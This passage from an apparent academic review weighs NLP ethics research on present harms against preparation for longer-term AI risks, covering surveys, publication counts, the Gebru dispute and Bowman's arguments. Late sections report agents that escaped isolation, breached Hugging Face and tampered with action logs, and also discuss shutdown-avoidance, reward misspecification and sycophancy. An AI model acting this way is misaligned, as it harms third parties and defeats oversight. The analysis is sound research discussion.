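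The 2023 survey found a mixture of hope and fear similar to the Metasurvey's, so the mixture was not peculiar to NLP. In the 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from human-level AI more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists, about a third of all respondents, gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

Critics of such polls often begin by questioning who answers them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what AI can do. The Harvard event is an extreme example of selection. Before it began, the audience's average answer to a nearly identical question about extinction was 50.5%, three times the researchers' figure. In the 2023 survey, most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which is reassuring but doesn't show whether the people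 who answered held different opinions from those who didn't.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked at the reasons behind experts' views on AI risk. He emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses, mostly from academics. About 9% of respondents were AI safety researchers. While 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% thought people generally overstated those risks, and 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about.

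At least some respondents must have agreed that researchers should be concerned even though they thought AGI was too distant to worry about. It is easy to say that one's profession should take a risk seriously. It may also have been easy for the Metasurvey's 58% to agree, since they didn't have to say what the field should give up to make room for AGI.

Field also found that 63% had never heard of, or knew only the name of, "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. People who knew less about AI safety tended to worry less. Reading about safety may have made people worry, though people who already worry are also more likely to read about it.

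Even careful researchers can confuse what people believe with what they expect others to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of its expert panel, LEAP, to predict how the panel would later describe progress in AI, but its report presented the answers as plain probabilities. The institute corrected the report after criticism, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*. The report now states that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to say in 2030 that progress had most closely matched the rapid scenario. The Metasurvey avoids this problem by asking for people's own opinions separately from their guesses about others' opinions.

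Later forecasts still differ widely. In a 2025 LEAP survey, a quarter of experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30%. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, asked when AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours or more. The median expert gave even odds that this would happen in 2030 or earlier, while people with a strong forecasting record said 2028 and the public said 2037.

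AI Impacts has since polled 1,580 researchers for its 2024 round. The title of *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up their view as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Across these polls, many researchers take catastrophe seriously, but the share depends heavily on the question.

### Papers on safety and papers on ethics

Publications are a better guide to what researchers work on. Roytburg and Miller looked for work on AI safety and AI ethics in 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences, including the main NLP conferences.

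They listed 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. If a paper matched at least one, a language model read its title and abstract to check that safety or ethics was its main subject. This left 6,442 papers, which were then labeled by keyword. Papers that matched only safety terms were "pure safety" (2,874), those that matched only ethics terms were "pure ethics" (2,959), and those that matched both were "mixed" (609).

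"Safety" here covers much more than longer-term risks. The safety list includes "existential risk" and "shutdown problem", but also "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into ignoring its rules), "explainability", "testing" and "validation". A paper on stopping current chatbots from insulting their users could count as safety. "Job automation" and "economic displacement" are on the ethics list instead, although mass job loss is one of the main longer-term risks. The number of safety papers is therefore not a reliable measure of how many papers are about longer-term risks.

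Keyword matching also produces errors. On papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled by hand, the safety list matched 91% of safety papers but also 41% of unrelated ones. For ethics, the figures were 80% and 56%. The language model removed many irrelevant papers but did not correct the labels of those that remained, so a stray keyword could still get an ethics paper labelled "mixed".

Roytburg and Miller's best-known result is that 83.1% of collaborations took place within one group. They counted two people as collaborators if they had written a paper together, and included only authors with at least two papers in the collection. However, 51% of these 4,564 authors were mixed, meaning they worked on both subjects, which seems hard to reconcile with the 83.1% figure.

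Roytburg and Miller seem to have calculated their figure of 83.1% from collaborations within and between only two groups, safety authors and ethics authors. They also report that 73.5% of safety authors' collaborations were with other safety authors, and that 68.2% of ethics authors' collaborations were with other ethics authors. For every 100 collaborations between two safety authors, those percentages imply about 36 between a safety author and an ethics author, and 77 between two ethics authors. The share within one group is then 177 out of 213, which matches the 83.1% and leaves no room for collaborations with a third group. Roytburg and Miller must have either left mixed authors out or assigned each to one side, and their description of the result suggests that they left them out.

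If so, the 83.1% covers only the 2,236 regular authors who had never published across the divide. It is still well above the roughly 50% that random pairing would produce among them. But researchers usually write with colleagues who work on the same subject, so specialists in translation and in summarisation might look just as separate.

The 51% needs similar care, because an author with nine safety papers and one ethics paper counts as mixed. About 9% of people with only one paper in the collection were mixed, so much of the difference is probably because regular authors had more chances to match both lists.

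Other results suggest a milder division. Roytburg and Miller measured how many pairs of authors were linked by a chain of up to five collaborations. The share was 16.9% for pairs of one safety and one ethics author, 23.6% for pairs of two safety authors, and 15.0% for pairs of two ethics authors. By this measure, ethics researchers were slightly less connected to each other than to safety researchers.

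### Safety work at NLP conferences

Roytburg and Miller's figures for individual conferences combine safety and ethics.

| Source | Papers collected | Matched a keyword | Kept as safety or ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACL Anthology | 52,604 | 6,174 (11.7%) | 2,156 (4.1%) |
| AAAI (general AI) | 14,137 | 1,022 (7.2%) | 779 (5.5%) |
| ICLR (machine learning) | 10,599 | 613 (5.8%) | 602 (5.7%) |
| ICML (machine learning) | 7,979 | 449 (5.6%) | 406 (5.1%) |
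| NeurIPS (machine learning) | 15,407 | 1,970 (12.8%) | 1,038 (6.7%) |

NLP's last place in the final column doesn't prove that the field paid less attention to the subject. The language model kept 98% of the ICLR papers that had matched a keyword but only 35% of the NLP ones. NLP papers may use words such as "disinformation" and "hate speech" more often without being mainly about ethics, or the model may have classified papers from the two fields inconsistently. The model also had instructions to reject datasets without a new contribution to safety or ethics, which could exclude much NLP work.

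Even if all 2,156 papers in the Anthology were about safety, they would make up about one in 25 of those collected. The share about longer-term risks must be smaller still. Because these papers come from six years, the total can't show how fast the work grew.

The Metasurvey's list of research subfields reflects how the conferences were organised at the start of that growth. Michael and colleagues based its 22 entries on the tracks, or subject areas for submitted papers, at EMNLP 2021, ACL 2022 and NAACL 2022. "Ethics and NLP" was on the list, and 13% of respondents said that it fitted their recent work. The list had no entry for safety or alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. A researcher working on loss of control would have had to choose a neighbouring subject such as ethics or interpretability.

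In 2025, Roytburg and Miller complained that calls for papers tended to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. They were writing about AI research as a whole, but their complaint shows that safety had become an established category of its own. Separate tracks give authors a clear place to submit but may discourage papers that cover both.

### Was the field slow?

NLP's response to longer-term risks before 2023 can fairly be called slow. In mid-2022, the field had a conference track, committees and a new checklist for ethics, but nothing comparable for longer-term risks. Yet many active NLP authors already thought AGI should be a significant priority. Whether they should have acted sooner depends partly on what they could have foreseen about the technology.

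The description fits less well now if it refers to safety in the broad sense. Across the twelve conferences, safety papers are about as numerous as ethics papers, and they include much work on making current models harder to misuse. The description may still fit research on mass unemployment or loss of control, which these counts don't separate from the rest. To find out, researchers would need to read a random sample of Anthology papers from each year and record which risk each paper addresses and whether it concerns present systems or more capable ones.

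## The case for keeping the field's ethics on present harms

Many AI ethics researchers think NLP should concentrate on the harm existing systems do and on the companies responsible for it. They see most talk of superhuman machines as speculation, and some see it as marketing.

Some of the writing behind this view doesn't mention longer-term risks. Blodgett and colleagues, for example, criticised the research on present harms. Of the papers on bias that they surveyed, 32% had no apparent ethical motivation, and 16% gave only vague reasons or none. Blodgett and colleagues asked researchers to state whom a system harms, how, and why that is wrong. They also objected to proposing technical fixes without asking whether a system should exist. Researchers who took this advice would have years of work to do on existing systems.

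Later writers reject the longer-term agenda openly. The best known are Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru, who formerly co-led an AI ethics team at Google. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres criticised the ideas behind AGI in a 2024 paper. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argued against AI hype for general readers in *The AI Con* (2025).

### Stochastic parrots

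*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) asked whether language models had become too big. BERT, a Google model from 2019, had 340 million parameters and learned from 16 gigabytes of text. Two years later, Google's Switch-C had 1.6 trillion parameters and learned from 745 gigabytes.

Bender and colleagues argued that a larger collection of web text does not represent people more fairly. GPT-2's training data came from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were under 30. Another collection excluded every page containing any of about 400 words, mostly related to sex. That filter removes pornography, but also pages where gay and transgender people use some of those words about themselves. Bender and colleagues proposed that developers budget for documenting their data and collect only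 as much as the budget covers.

Bender and colleagues also objected to the energy that large models use. They cited an estimate that one training procedure, which included an automated search for a good model design, had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, as much as an average person causes in 57 years. A single training run for a basic version of BERT used roughly as much energy as a flight across the United States, though MIT Technology Review (2020), reporting on a draft of the paper, pointed out that researchers train a model many times during development. One model adds very little to global emissions, so the objection depends on how much energy the whole industry uses. Bender and colleagues were mainly concerned with who is harmed and who benefits. People in the Maldives may lose their land to rising seas, while developers build large models for English and none for Dhivehi, the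 Maldivian language.

The title of "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" refers to the claim that a language model strings words together according to probability, "without any reference to meaning". Readers supply the meaning themselves, because they are used to text that somebody wrote for a reason. Bender and colleagues feared that people would trust fluent mistranslations and that extremists would fill message boards with posts from invented supporters. They also thought that the race for higher test scores kept researchers from working on methods that need less data and would therefore help speakers of more languages.

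Much of this was a forecast, made when GPT-3 was less than a year old and few people had used a chatbot built on such a model. Two years later, the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* filed cases that ChatGPT had invented, which fits the prediction that people would mistake generated text for the words of someone accountable. Bender and colleagues also recommended "pre-mortems", in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works out why. Researchers who want the field to keep to present harms can therefore object to particular forecasts, but not to forecasting itself.

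### The departures from Google

When they wrote the paper, Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021), published in *Wired*, reconstructs the dispute. The paper had passed Google's internal review and been submitted to a conference when, in November 2020, Megan Kacholia, a Google executive, told Gebru to withdraw it or remove her name and those of several colleagues. Gebru's manager then read her a list of the paper's supposed faults. According to Gebru's notes and recollection, the complaints were that the paper treated its topics casually and was too bleak about the technology.

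Gebru offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and made its review process more open. Otherwise, she wrote, she would leave once her team could manage without her. She also accused Google of "silencing marginalized voices" in an email to a list for women at Google Brain, the company's AI lab. Kacholia rejected the offer and told Gebru that her employment would end sooner than she had proposed, partly because of that email.

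Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. Jeff Dean, the head of research, told staff that the paper was subpar and that its authors had not followed the approval process. Gebru blamed racism, sexism and censorship. Mitchell, who thought discrimination had played a part, wrote a script to search her work email for notes on incidents she considered discriminatory, according to Simonite's sources at the company. Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had broken its code of conduct and security policies and taken confidential documents.

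These accounts don't settle whether Google wanted Gebru gone because of the paper, her emails or both. The pressure on the authors is better documented. According to the paper's acknowledgements, an employer required some of the seven authors to remove their names. The published version lists four, including a "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether", and Bender (2021) named all seven in a talk. Companies commonly control what employees publish under their name, and Google may sincerely have thought the paper weak. But the conference's reviewers accepted it, and many AI researchers who read the draft found it unremarkable.

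The dispute made the paper famous. Thousands of Google employees and outside experts signed a protest letter. The argument also moved from the size of language models to whether anyone should trust a company to study the harms of its own products. Simonite notes that independent experts treat toxicity research by chemical companies with suspicion, whereas company researchers are central to the study of AI's harms. The question is awkward for NLP, where about a third of papers have a company author.

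### Known harms and known victims

On 28 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter. Its main demand, reproduced in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), was that AI labs stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Three days later, Gebru and her listed co-authors on the stochastic parrots paper replied on the website of her research institute, DAIR (2023). They complained that the letter dealt with "powerful digital minds" and ignored exploited workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power.

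Their complaint suggests this argument:

1. Language technology already harms people whom researchers can find and talk to.
2. Harm from far more capable systems is hypothetical, so nobody can check whether research is preventing it.
3. Researchers have limited time and should spend it on harms they can observe and remedies they can test.
4. Therefore, NLP's ethics should keep to present harms.

The first premise is well supported. A researcher can measure how often a filter removes harmless posts in African American English, change the filter, and measure again. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quotes Mitchell on the moral side of the argument: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

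The third premise is too strong. Engineers rightly write earthquake codes without knowing when an earthquake will happen or whom the codes will protect. Uncertainty is a reason to give a risk less weight, but how much less depends on how bad the outcome would be and whether anyone can do something about it.

When asked about present dangers such as biometric surveillance, Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said that once everyone is extinct, other issues "cease to even matter". *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) quotes this as a sign of what the AI safety movement leaves out. Tegmark's remark is true, but it doesn't help an NLP researcher choose a project, because that choice also depends on how likely extinction is and whether the project would make it less likely.

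The second premise is truer of some risks than others. Researchers can already measure AI persuasion, for example, while some present harms are hard to verify, including the deaths in the lawsuits against OpenAI.

The argument still supports giving known harms a large share of the field's attention and preferring testable research on future systems, but it doesn't justify leaving future systems out.

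### Responsibility for what systems do

Bender, Gebru and their co-authors also object to the way people talk about AI. In the 2023 reply, they wrote that accountability lies "not with the artifacts but with their builders". Gebru told The Markup that calling models intelligent lets companies give up their responsibility to build safe systems. She told Time that the image of a sentient machine helps hide the poorly paid workers the industry depends on.

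1. People design AI systems, choose the training data and decide where to use the results.
2. Describing a system as a mind that makes decisions draws attention away from those people.
3. Discussions of longer-term risks depend on such descriptions.
4. Therefore, the field should set those discussions aside and work on holding companies to account.

The first two premises are convincing. If an employer tells an applicant that "the AI" rejected her, she may not think to ask who chose the training data or set the cut-off. But careful wording solves only part of the problem. Workday and its customers could each blame the other without mentioning an AI, and the applicant may still not know whom to sue. Rules that require companies to disclose their training data and answer for their products' output, as the 2023 reply demanded, would help her more.

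But a person can accept all of that and still worry about future systems, because the third premise is false. People can fear losing control of a system without believing that it is conscious or that its makers are innocent. A chemical company is responsible for a leak that it can't contain, and the possibility of a leak is a reason to inspect the plant beforehand. Similarly, OpenAI was responsible for its flattering GPT-4o update even though it didn't intend the flattery.

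The pause letter also called on AI labs to stop certain training runs and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't. Its language about digital minds may well have misled readers, but its demands placed responsibility on the people building the systems. Even its critics endorsed some of its proposals, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media.

The claim about responsibility is almost entirely right, but it is not a reason to confine the field's ethics to present harms, because companies will also be responsible for what their future systems do.

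### The motives behind forecasts of powerful AI

Critics have two explanations for the attention that AGI receives. One is money, and the other is a set of beliefs about humanity's future.

The argument from money is the simpler one:

1. AI companies gain investment and influence when people believe they will soon build something immensely powerful.
2. These companies and their backers are behind many of the forecasts.
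3. A claim deserves less trust when the people making it profit from others believing it.
4. Therefore, NLP researchers should not let forecasts of AGI, hopeful or fearful, set their agenda.

Good evidence supports the first premise. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, cites a news report that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defined AGI as AI that can make $100 billion in profits. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) quotes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wrote in 2023 that slowing AI down would lead to preventable deaths, which he called "a form of murder". Andreessen invests in technology companies, so he has an obvious interest in that belief.

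Warnings about extinction can also benefit an AI company, because they make its product sound extremely powerful. In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, as Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The Future of Life Institute's largest listed donor in 2021 was Elon Musk's foundation, which gave about €3.5 million, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Musk co-founded OpenAI and left in 2018.

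But not everyone who warns about AI has a product to sell. Geoffrey Hinton, who also signed the May statement, was an emeritus professor and had just left Google. Yoshua Bengio, another leading academic, signed the pause letter. The 2023 reply anticipated this point, describing academics in AI as largely "financially beholden to Silicon Valley". Many are, and so are many NLP researchers who study present harms. Gebru and Mitchell worked for Google when they criticised the kind of model that Google was putting into its search engine. Funding is a reason to check a claim carefully, but it doesn't show that the claim is false.

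The commercial explanation also fits the pause letter poorly. A six-month halt on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 would have hurt OpenAI, which led the market. But it might have helped rivals catch up, so the motives of some signatories remain open to question.

Gebru and Torres offer a second explanation. They use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to enhance human beings with technology, and longtermists give great moral weight to the far future. In the summary on DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* page, Gebru and Torres trace much of the drive to build AGI to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They argue that its discriminatory attitudes persist among people building AGI, and that these people use the language of safety to evade accountability.

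Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label explains anything, since it covers a loosely connected group of beliefs. Even if the history is right, it doesn't refute a forecast. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the idea of statistical correlation, which NLP researchers use every day. They judge a correlation by the data and can judge a forecast the same way. The history is more relevant to values. If someone argues that researchers should neglect people alive today for the sake of trillions who might live later, it is fair to ask whose lives people have used that reasoning to discount before.

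Gebru and Torres also make a practical argument, which Jaiswal (2025) summarizes for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Engineers can test a translation system because they know what it is for, but a system meant to do everything has no defined range of uses to test. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) likewise calls for more specific goals. The testing problem is a strong reason not to build such systems, and a reason to worry about them if companies build them anyway. On this point, the critics have more in common with AI safety researchers than either side usually admits.

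The argument from motives therefore supports demanding independent evidence for any company's forecast. It says little about whether the forecast is true.

### Who should set the priorities

The last argument concerns power:

1. Choosing which harms to work on involves value judgements as well as technical knowledge.
2. The people a system harms know things about it that its developers don't, and they pay for its mistakes.
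3. At present, developers and their funders make most of the choices.
4. Therefore, those who bear today's harms should set the field's priorities, which would keep its ethics on present harms.

Blodgett and colleagues illustrate the third premise with an example from a book by the sociologist Ruha Benjamin. An Apple employee working on speech recognition for several varieties of English asked why African American English was not among them. His boss replied that Apple's products were for the "premium market". Blodgett and colleagues want researchers to ask whether affected communities want a system at all, and how it harms them when it works badly. A speaker of African American English might tell a developer that having a post removed matters less to her than having to change how she writes.

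Critics also suspect that people in comfortable positions worry about extinction because it is one of the few AI harms that could affect them. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) lists this among the ethics community's complaints about alignment research.

Silva and Oduro looked for signs of such a bias in 69,290 papers from ten machine-learning, NLP and ethics conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used a language model to assign each paper to one category based on its title and abstract. The share of papers on AI safety grew from 0.5% to 6.4%, overtaking the share on ethics. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Silva and Oduro conclude that the definition of safety determines whether a group's harm counts as catastrophe or as mere bias.

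Their method makes part of this result unavoidable. Each paper could have only one main category, and the definition of ethics included discrimination, while the definition of safety covered misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. A paper mainly about a chatbot's racist output would normally count as ethics, even if it was also about safety in the ordinary sense. Still, hardly any safety papers mentioned race even in passing, which the method would have allowed.

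Company policy provides further evidence for this case. Silva and Oduro note that AI developers' safety frameworks generally set thresholds for dangerous weapons, hacking and loss of control. Most have none for racial discrimination, though NVIDIA's and Cohere's cover discriminatory harms. More frameworks would probably mention racial discrimination if people disadvantaged by dialect filters and résumé screeners had helped write them.

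The premises are persuasive, but the second half of the conclusion doesn't follow from them. Nobody has shown that affected people would restrict the field to present harms. In the Metasurvey, women and minority researchers were more likely than others to find an AI catastrophe plausible, and the ordinary users Karamolegkou and colleagues surveyed often mentioned unemployment. Neither group represents the people these systems harm most, but a translator who is losing work to machines might well want researchers to study mass job loss.

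A risk of catastrophe also affects everyone, including people who have never used a chatbot. The 2023 reply said that immigrants, gig workers, artists and others "should have a say". That demand is more modest and easier to defend than asking that any one group decide, and it leaves room for specialists to explain risks that few people have had reason to consider.

Researchers could find out what such groups want by bringing together content moderators, translators, speakers of African American English and people with aphasia, letting them question researchers from both AI ethics and AI safety, and asking them to divide an imaginary research budget. If they gave most of the money to present harms, the argument would be much stronger. Until someone tries this, the argument supports giving affected people a real part in setting the agenda, but it does not establish what that agenda should be.

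## The case for preparing for longer-term risks

In 2021, Bowman made the case for preparing for longer-term risks, and he revised it the next year, at a time when NLP papers rarely discussed catastrophe. He expected language systems to keep improving, because even if researchers ran out of ideas, the falling price of computing would let them train larger models. He thought better systems would disrupt education, medicine and law over years or decades, and make mass surveillance and misinformation much more effective. Researchers who want their careers to do more good than harm therefore have reason to think about effects that haven't happened yet.

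He also pointed out that a sizeable group of philosophers, economists and machine-learning researchers outside NLP already thought highly capable AI would be extremely dangerous by default. One foundation alone had spent more than $200 million on the subject. After OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, these researchers increasingly studied language models, which are central to NLP.

### Act on the concern or correct it

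Bowman concluded that NLP should either act on the concern or correct it. If the concern is sound, the field should put less effort into making models bigger and more into understanding, testing and controlling them, and should press for better oversight of large-scale research. If it rests on a misunderstanding, NLP researchers are well placed to explain the mistake. That could free a lot of money for better uses and make it less likely that a frightened public or its regulators would block useful technology.

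Neither course requires believing that catastrophe is likely. Someone who puts the chance at one in a million can accept the argument and spend a year showing why the worry is mistaken. NLP researchers have no duty to rebut every mistaken fear, but this one concerns the systems they build and already influences funders and politicians.

Many researchers can't tell whether the worries about longer-term risks are sound. To decide whether to prepare for those risks or set them aside, they would first need to know what current systems can do and how fast that is changing. This is partly why Bowman objected to papers that understate what models can do.

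He thought such papers also hinder work on present harms. An employer who sees a résumé screener work has little reason to trust a researcher who says the software understands nothing, and may then ignore the same researcher's accurate warning that it discriminates.

### Four hypotheses about powerful systems

Bowman sorted the writing on catastrophe into four groups of hypotheses.

**Unaccountable organisations.** The first companies or governments to build highly capable AI could become very powerful and need far fewer skilled staff. Thousands of Google employees signed the protest letter after Gebru's departure. If AI did most of Google's research, its managers could more easily ignore such a letter because they would depend less on the people who signed it.

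A system may be trained on the wrong objective. Suppose a phone company trains a chatbot to reduce complaints. The chatbot could solve customers' problems, or it could make complaining so tedious that they give up. The number of complaints is a reasonable measure of satisfaction until a system is trained to lower it. Even when the objective is well chosen, training may produce a system that pursues a slightly different one, and nobody may notice until the system meets an unfamiliar situation.

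Instrumental convergence, mentioned earlier, is the pursuit of power as a means to other goals. A system designed to prove theorems would prove more with more computers, and none if someone switched it off. If it were capable enough, it would have a reason to acquire computers and avoid being switched off, though nobody had given it either aim.

Engineers can't read the numbers inside a language model the way they read an ordinary program, so they rely heavily on tests. Tests can miss problems, as OpenAI's did when a GPT-4o update made the model flatter users. Bowman added that people will want to use a capable system as soon as they can afford it, even if nobody has shown that it is safe. Safe systems therefore have to be nearly as cheap and easy to build as unsafe ones.

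Bowman admitted that none of these arguments was conclusive. He said that, as far as he knew, they had all withstood straightforward attempts to falsify them, but this is weak support because claims about systems that don't exist are hard to falsify. The hypotheses also need separate evidence. For example, a company could become unaccountable with AI that always did what it was told. The critics who replied to the 2023 pause letter were also worried about concentrated power.

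### When a small probability matters

Bowman wrote that "even a small risk of a globally significant catastrophe warrants a dramatic response". People usually justify this view by multiplying how bad an outcome would be by how likely it is.

Suppose there is a 1% chance this century of an AI catastrophe that kills a billion people. The expected number of deaths is then 10 million. A research programme that cut the chance from 1% to 0.99% would save 100,000 lives on average, although it would very probably make no difference. If the same researchers could instead save 50 lives for certain by improving hospital translation, the programme would still save 2,000 times as many lives on average.

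All these numbers are invented, and the answer changes completely with different ones.

| Assumption | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|
| The chance is 1%, and research cuts it by a hundredth | 100,000 |
| The chance is one in ten million, and research cuts it by a hundredth | 1 |
| The chance is 1%, and research doesn't change it | 0 |
| The chance is 1%, and research raises it to 1.01% | −100,000 |

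There is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate their probability, as an insurer can do with house fires. Hinton once estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI would end humanity within 30 years, according to The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*. His estimate is an opinion, as are the answers in the surveys described earlier. Someone who multiplies a made-up probability by a large enough number of deaths can make almost any feared catastrophe outweigh every known harm.

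A high probability of harm wouldn't be enough to justify research on a risk either. If no research could lower that probability, researchers should improve hospital translation instead. Some research might make things worse, for example by showing people how to build a model that deceives its testers.

The comparison also has to include the best other use of the researchers' time. Work on pandemics also offers a small chance of saving very many people, so a project on AI would have to be a better use of their time than both pandemic work and the translation project.

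Bowman's sentence is therefore too strong, because a dramatic response makes sense only if it is likely to help. But the calculation shows that a low probability alone does not justify ignoring a risk.

### Whether the evidence is too weak

Critics can fairly say that untested hypotheses are a poor basis for a research agenda. In 2021, Bowman could answer them with little more than argument, but there is now some evidence from real systems.

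In July 2026, OpenAI was running about 1,200 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer) on hacking tests. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes how they coordinated over a makeshift message board and got onto the internet without permission. They then broke into Hugging Face to obtain private information and tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

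Internet access was useful for the agents' task, so the incident fits the hypothesis that AI systems may seek power as a means to other goals. The evidence is limited because the agents were already working on hacking and had a short, narrow assignment. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hugging Face also detected and contained the intrusion on its own. The incident shows that current systems can go well beyond their instructions, but not how likely this is to end in catastrophe.

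Chan and colleagues' September paper is mainly about whether AI could speed up its own development. Its 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio, Jakub Pachocki (OpenAI's chief scientist) and Jack Clark (a co-founder of Anthropic). They define an "intelligence explosion" as AI doing so much of the research on AI that years of progress take months or less. They think AI could automate most of this research within a few years. If it matched experts at today's running costs, a single company's computers could do the work of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies now employ.

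Each generation of AI would then help to build a better one, but discoveries might get harder to make. Economists compare the two effects with a number called r, which is roughly how many times software doubles in efficiency when total research effort doubles. If r is 1.5, doubling total research effort makes software about 2.8 times as efficient. The same computers can then run about 2.8 times as many AI researchers, so progress accelerates. If r is below 1, progress slows.

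Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, it would be ten times as fast about 18 months after full automation.

Several things could slow or prevent an explosion. Researchers have to test new ideas on computers, and if the tests must grow along with the models, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause an explosion. Training runs can also last three months or more, and some tasks may be hard to automate. Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and mixed, and say that the gains from automation are not yet large enough to start an explosion.

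Other researchers doubt that an intelligence explosion is coming. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that some observers see the start of a feedback loop, while others compare AI tools to the spreadsheets that replaced paper. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading companies.

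The evidence is therefore good enough to justify measuring how fast automation is advancing, but too thin to support a confident forecast.

### Who is making the case

Some of the people making this case work for AI companies. Pachocki, Clark and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, signed the September paper in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). The economist Anton Korinek lists both the University of Virginia and Anthropic as affiliations. Dawn Song and Ben Bariach list only universities, though a July list of signatories to an open letter gives their employers as Meta and Microsoft. Most of the other authors, including Hinton and Bengio, list universities or research organisations.

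Bowman was at New York University when he wrote his paper. His funders included Apple, the US National Science Foundation, and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy. Bowman has since moved to Anthropic, which is his listed affiliation on the July list.

Much of the data comes from companies too. Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. Outsiders can't easily check this figure. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report such figures in a standard form and letting independent auditors inspect their work. These proposals would also help sceptics, because an auditor might find that a company had exaggerated.

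### The employees' letter

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by employees of leading AI companies, warns that automated research could make AI advance faster than people can understand or control it. The employees ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

They published it on 28 July, soon after the Hugging Face attack, and 1,386 people had signed it by a later count. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list of signatories from the first day, has 1,134 entries, some of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of these people and OpenAI employed 330.

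The letter resembles Bowman's argument. It calls for the means to slow down but leaves open whether anyone should use them. The blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that people could sign without endorsing a particular view of the risks. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic signed even though he doesn't think the present pace is dangerous. Danny Sawyer of Google fears that a careless attempt at pacing could do more harm than good, but he signed because he would prefer a plan to something governments improvise in a crisis.

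These employees see systems before the public does, so their worry deserves some weight. But they chose to sign, just as the Metasurvey's respondents chose to respond, and the number of signatures can't show what share of their colleagues agree. Some of their employers might also benefit from a coordinated slowdown, which could protect the companies already ahead.

### Whether anyone can reduce the risk

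An NLP researcher may accept that the danger is real and still see nothing useful to do about it. Much of the difficulty, as the letter describes it, is that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and no tools exist for coordinating a slowdown.

Politics has made this harder. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that a delay of even a year or two would greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to improve safety. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that Donald Trump refused to give up America's lead over China, and that Beijing called the proposals "fearmongering". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a commentary on the essay, Downes (2026) doubts that Amodei's measures would address the danger he describes.

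These are good reasons to doubt that the industry will slow down soon, but weaker reasons to avoid technical research, because a better way to find faults in a model could help whether development is fast or slow. Companies in a hurry would still use it only if it took little time and money.

Preparing early would waste some effort, because a method that works on today's models may fail on very different ones, and Bowman acknowledged in 2021 that research on controlling advanced AI had no clear agenda. But if Chan and colleagues are even roughly right about the speed of automation, researchers who wait for a dangerous system to arrive would have very little time to study it.

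### What NLP can contribute

Evaluation is the most obvious contribution NLP researchers can make, since they have long experience of testing language systems. Bowman asked for better tests and for tools for examining each new model quickly. He also wanted better forecasts of what larger models would do. Existing forecasts mostly predicted how well a model would guess the next word, which is a poor guide to whether it could, for example, break into a server.

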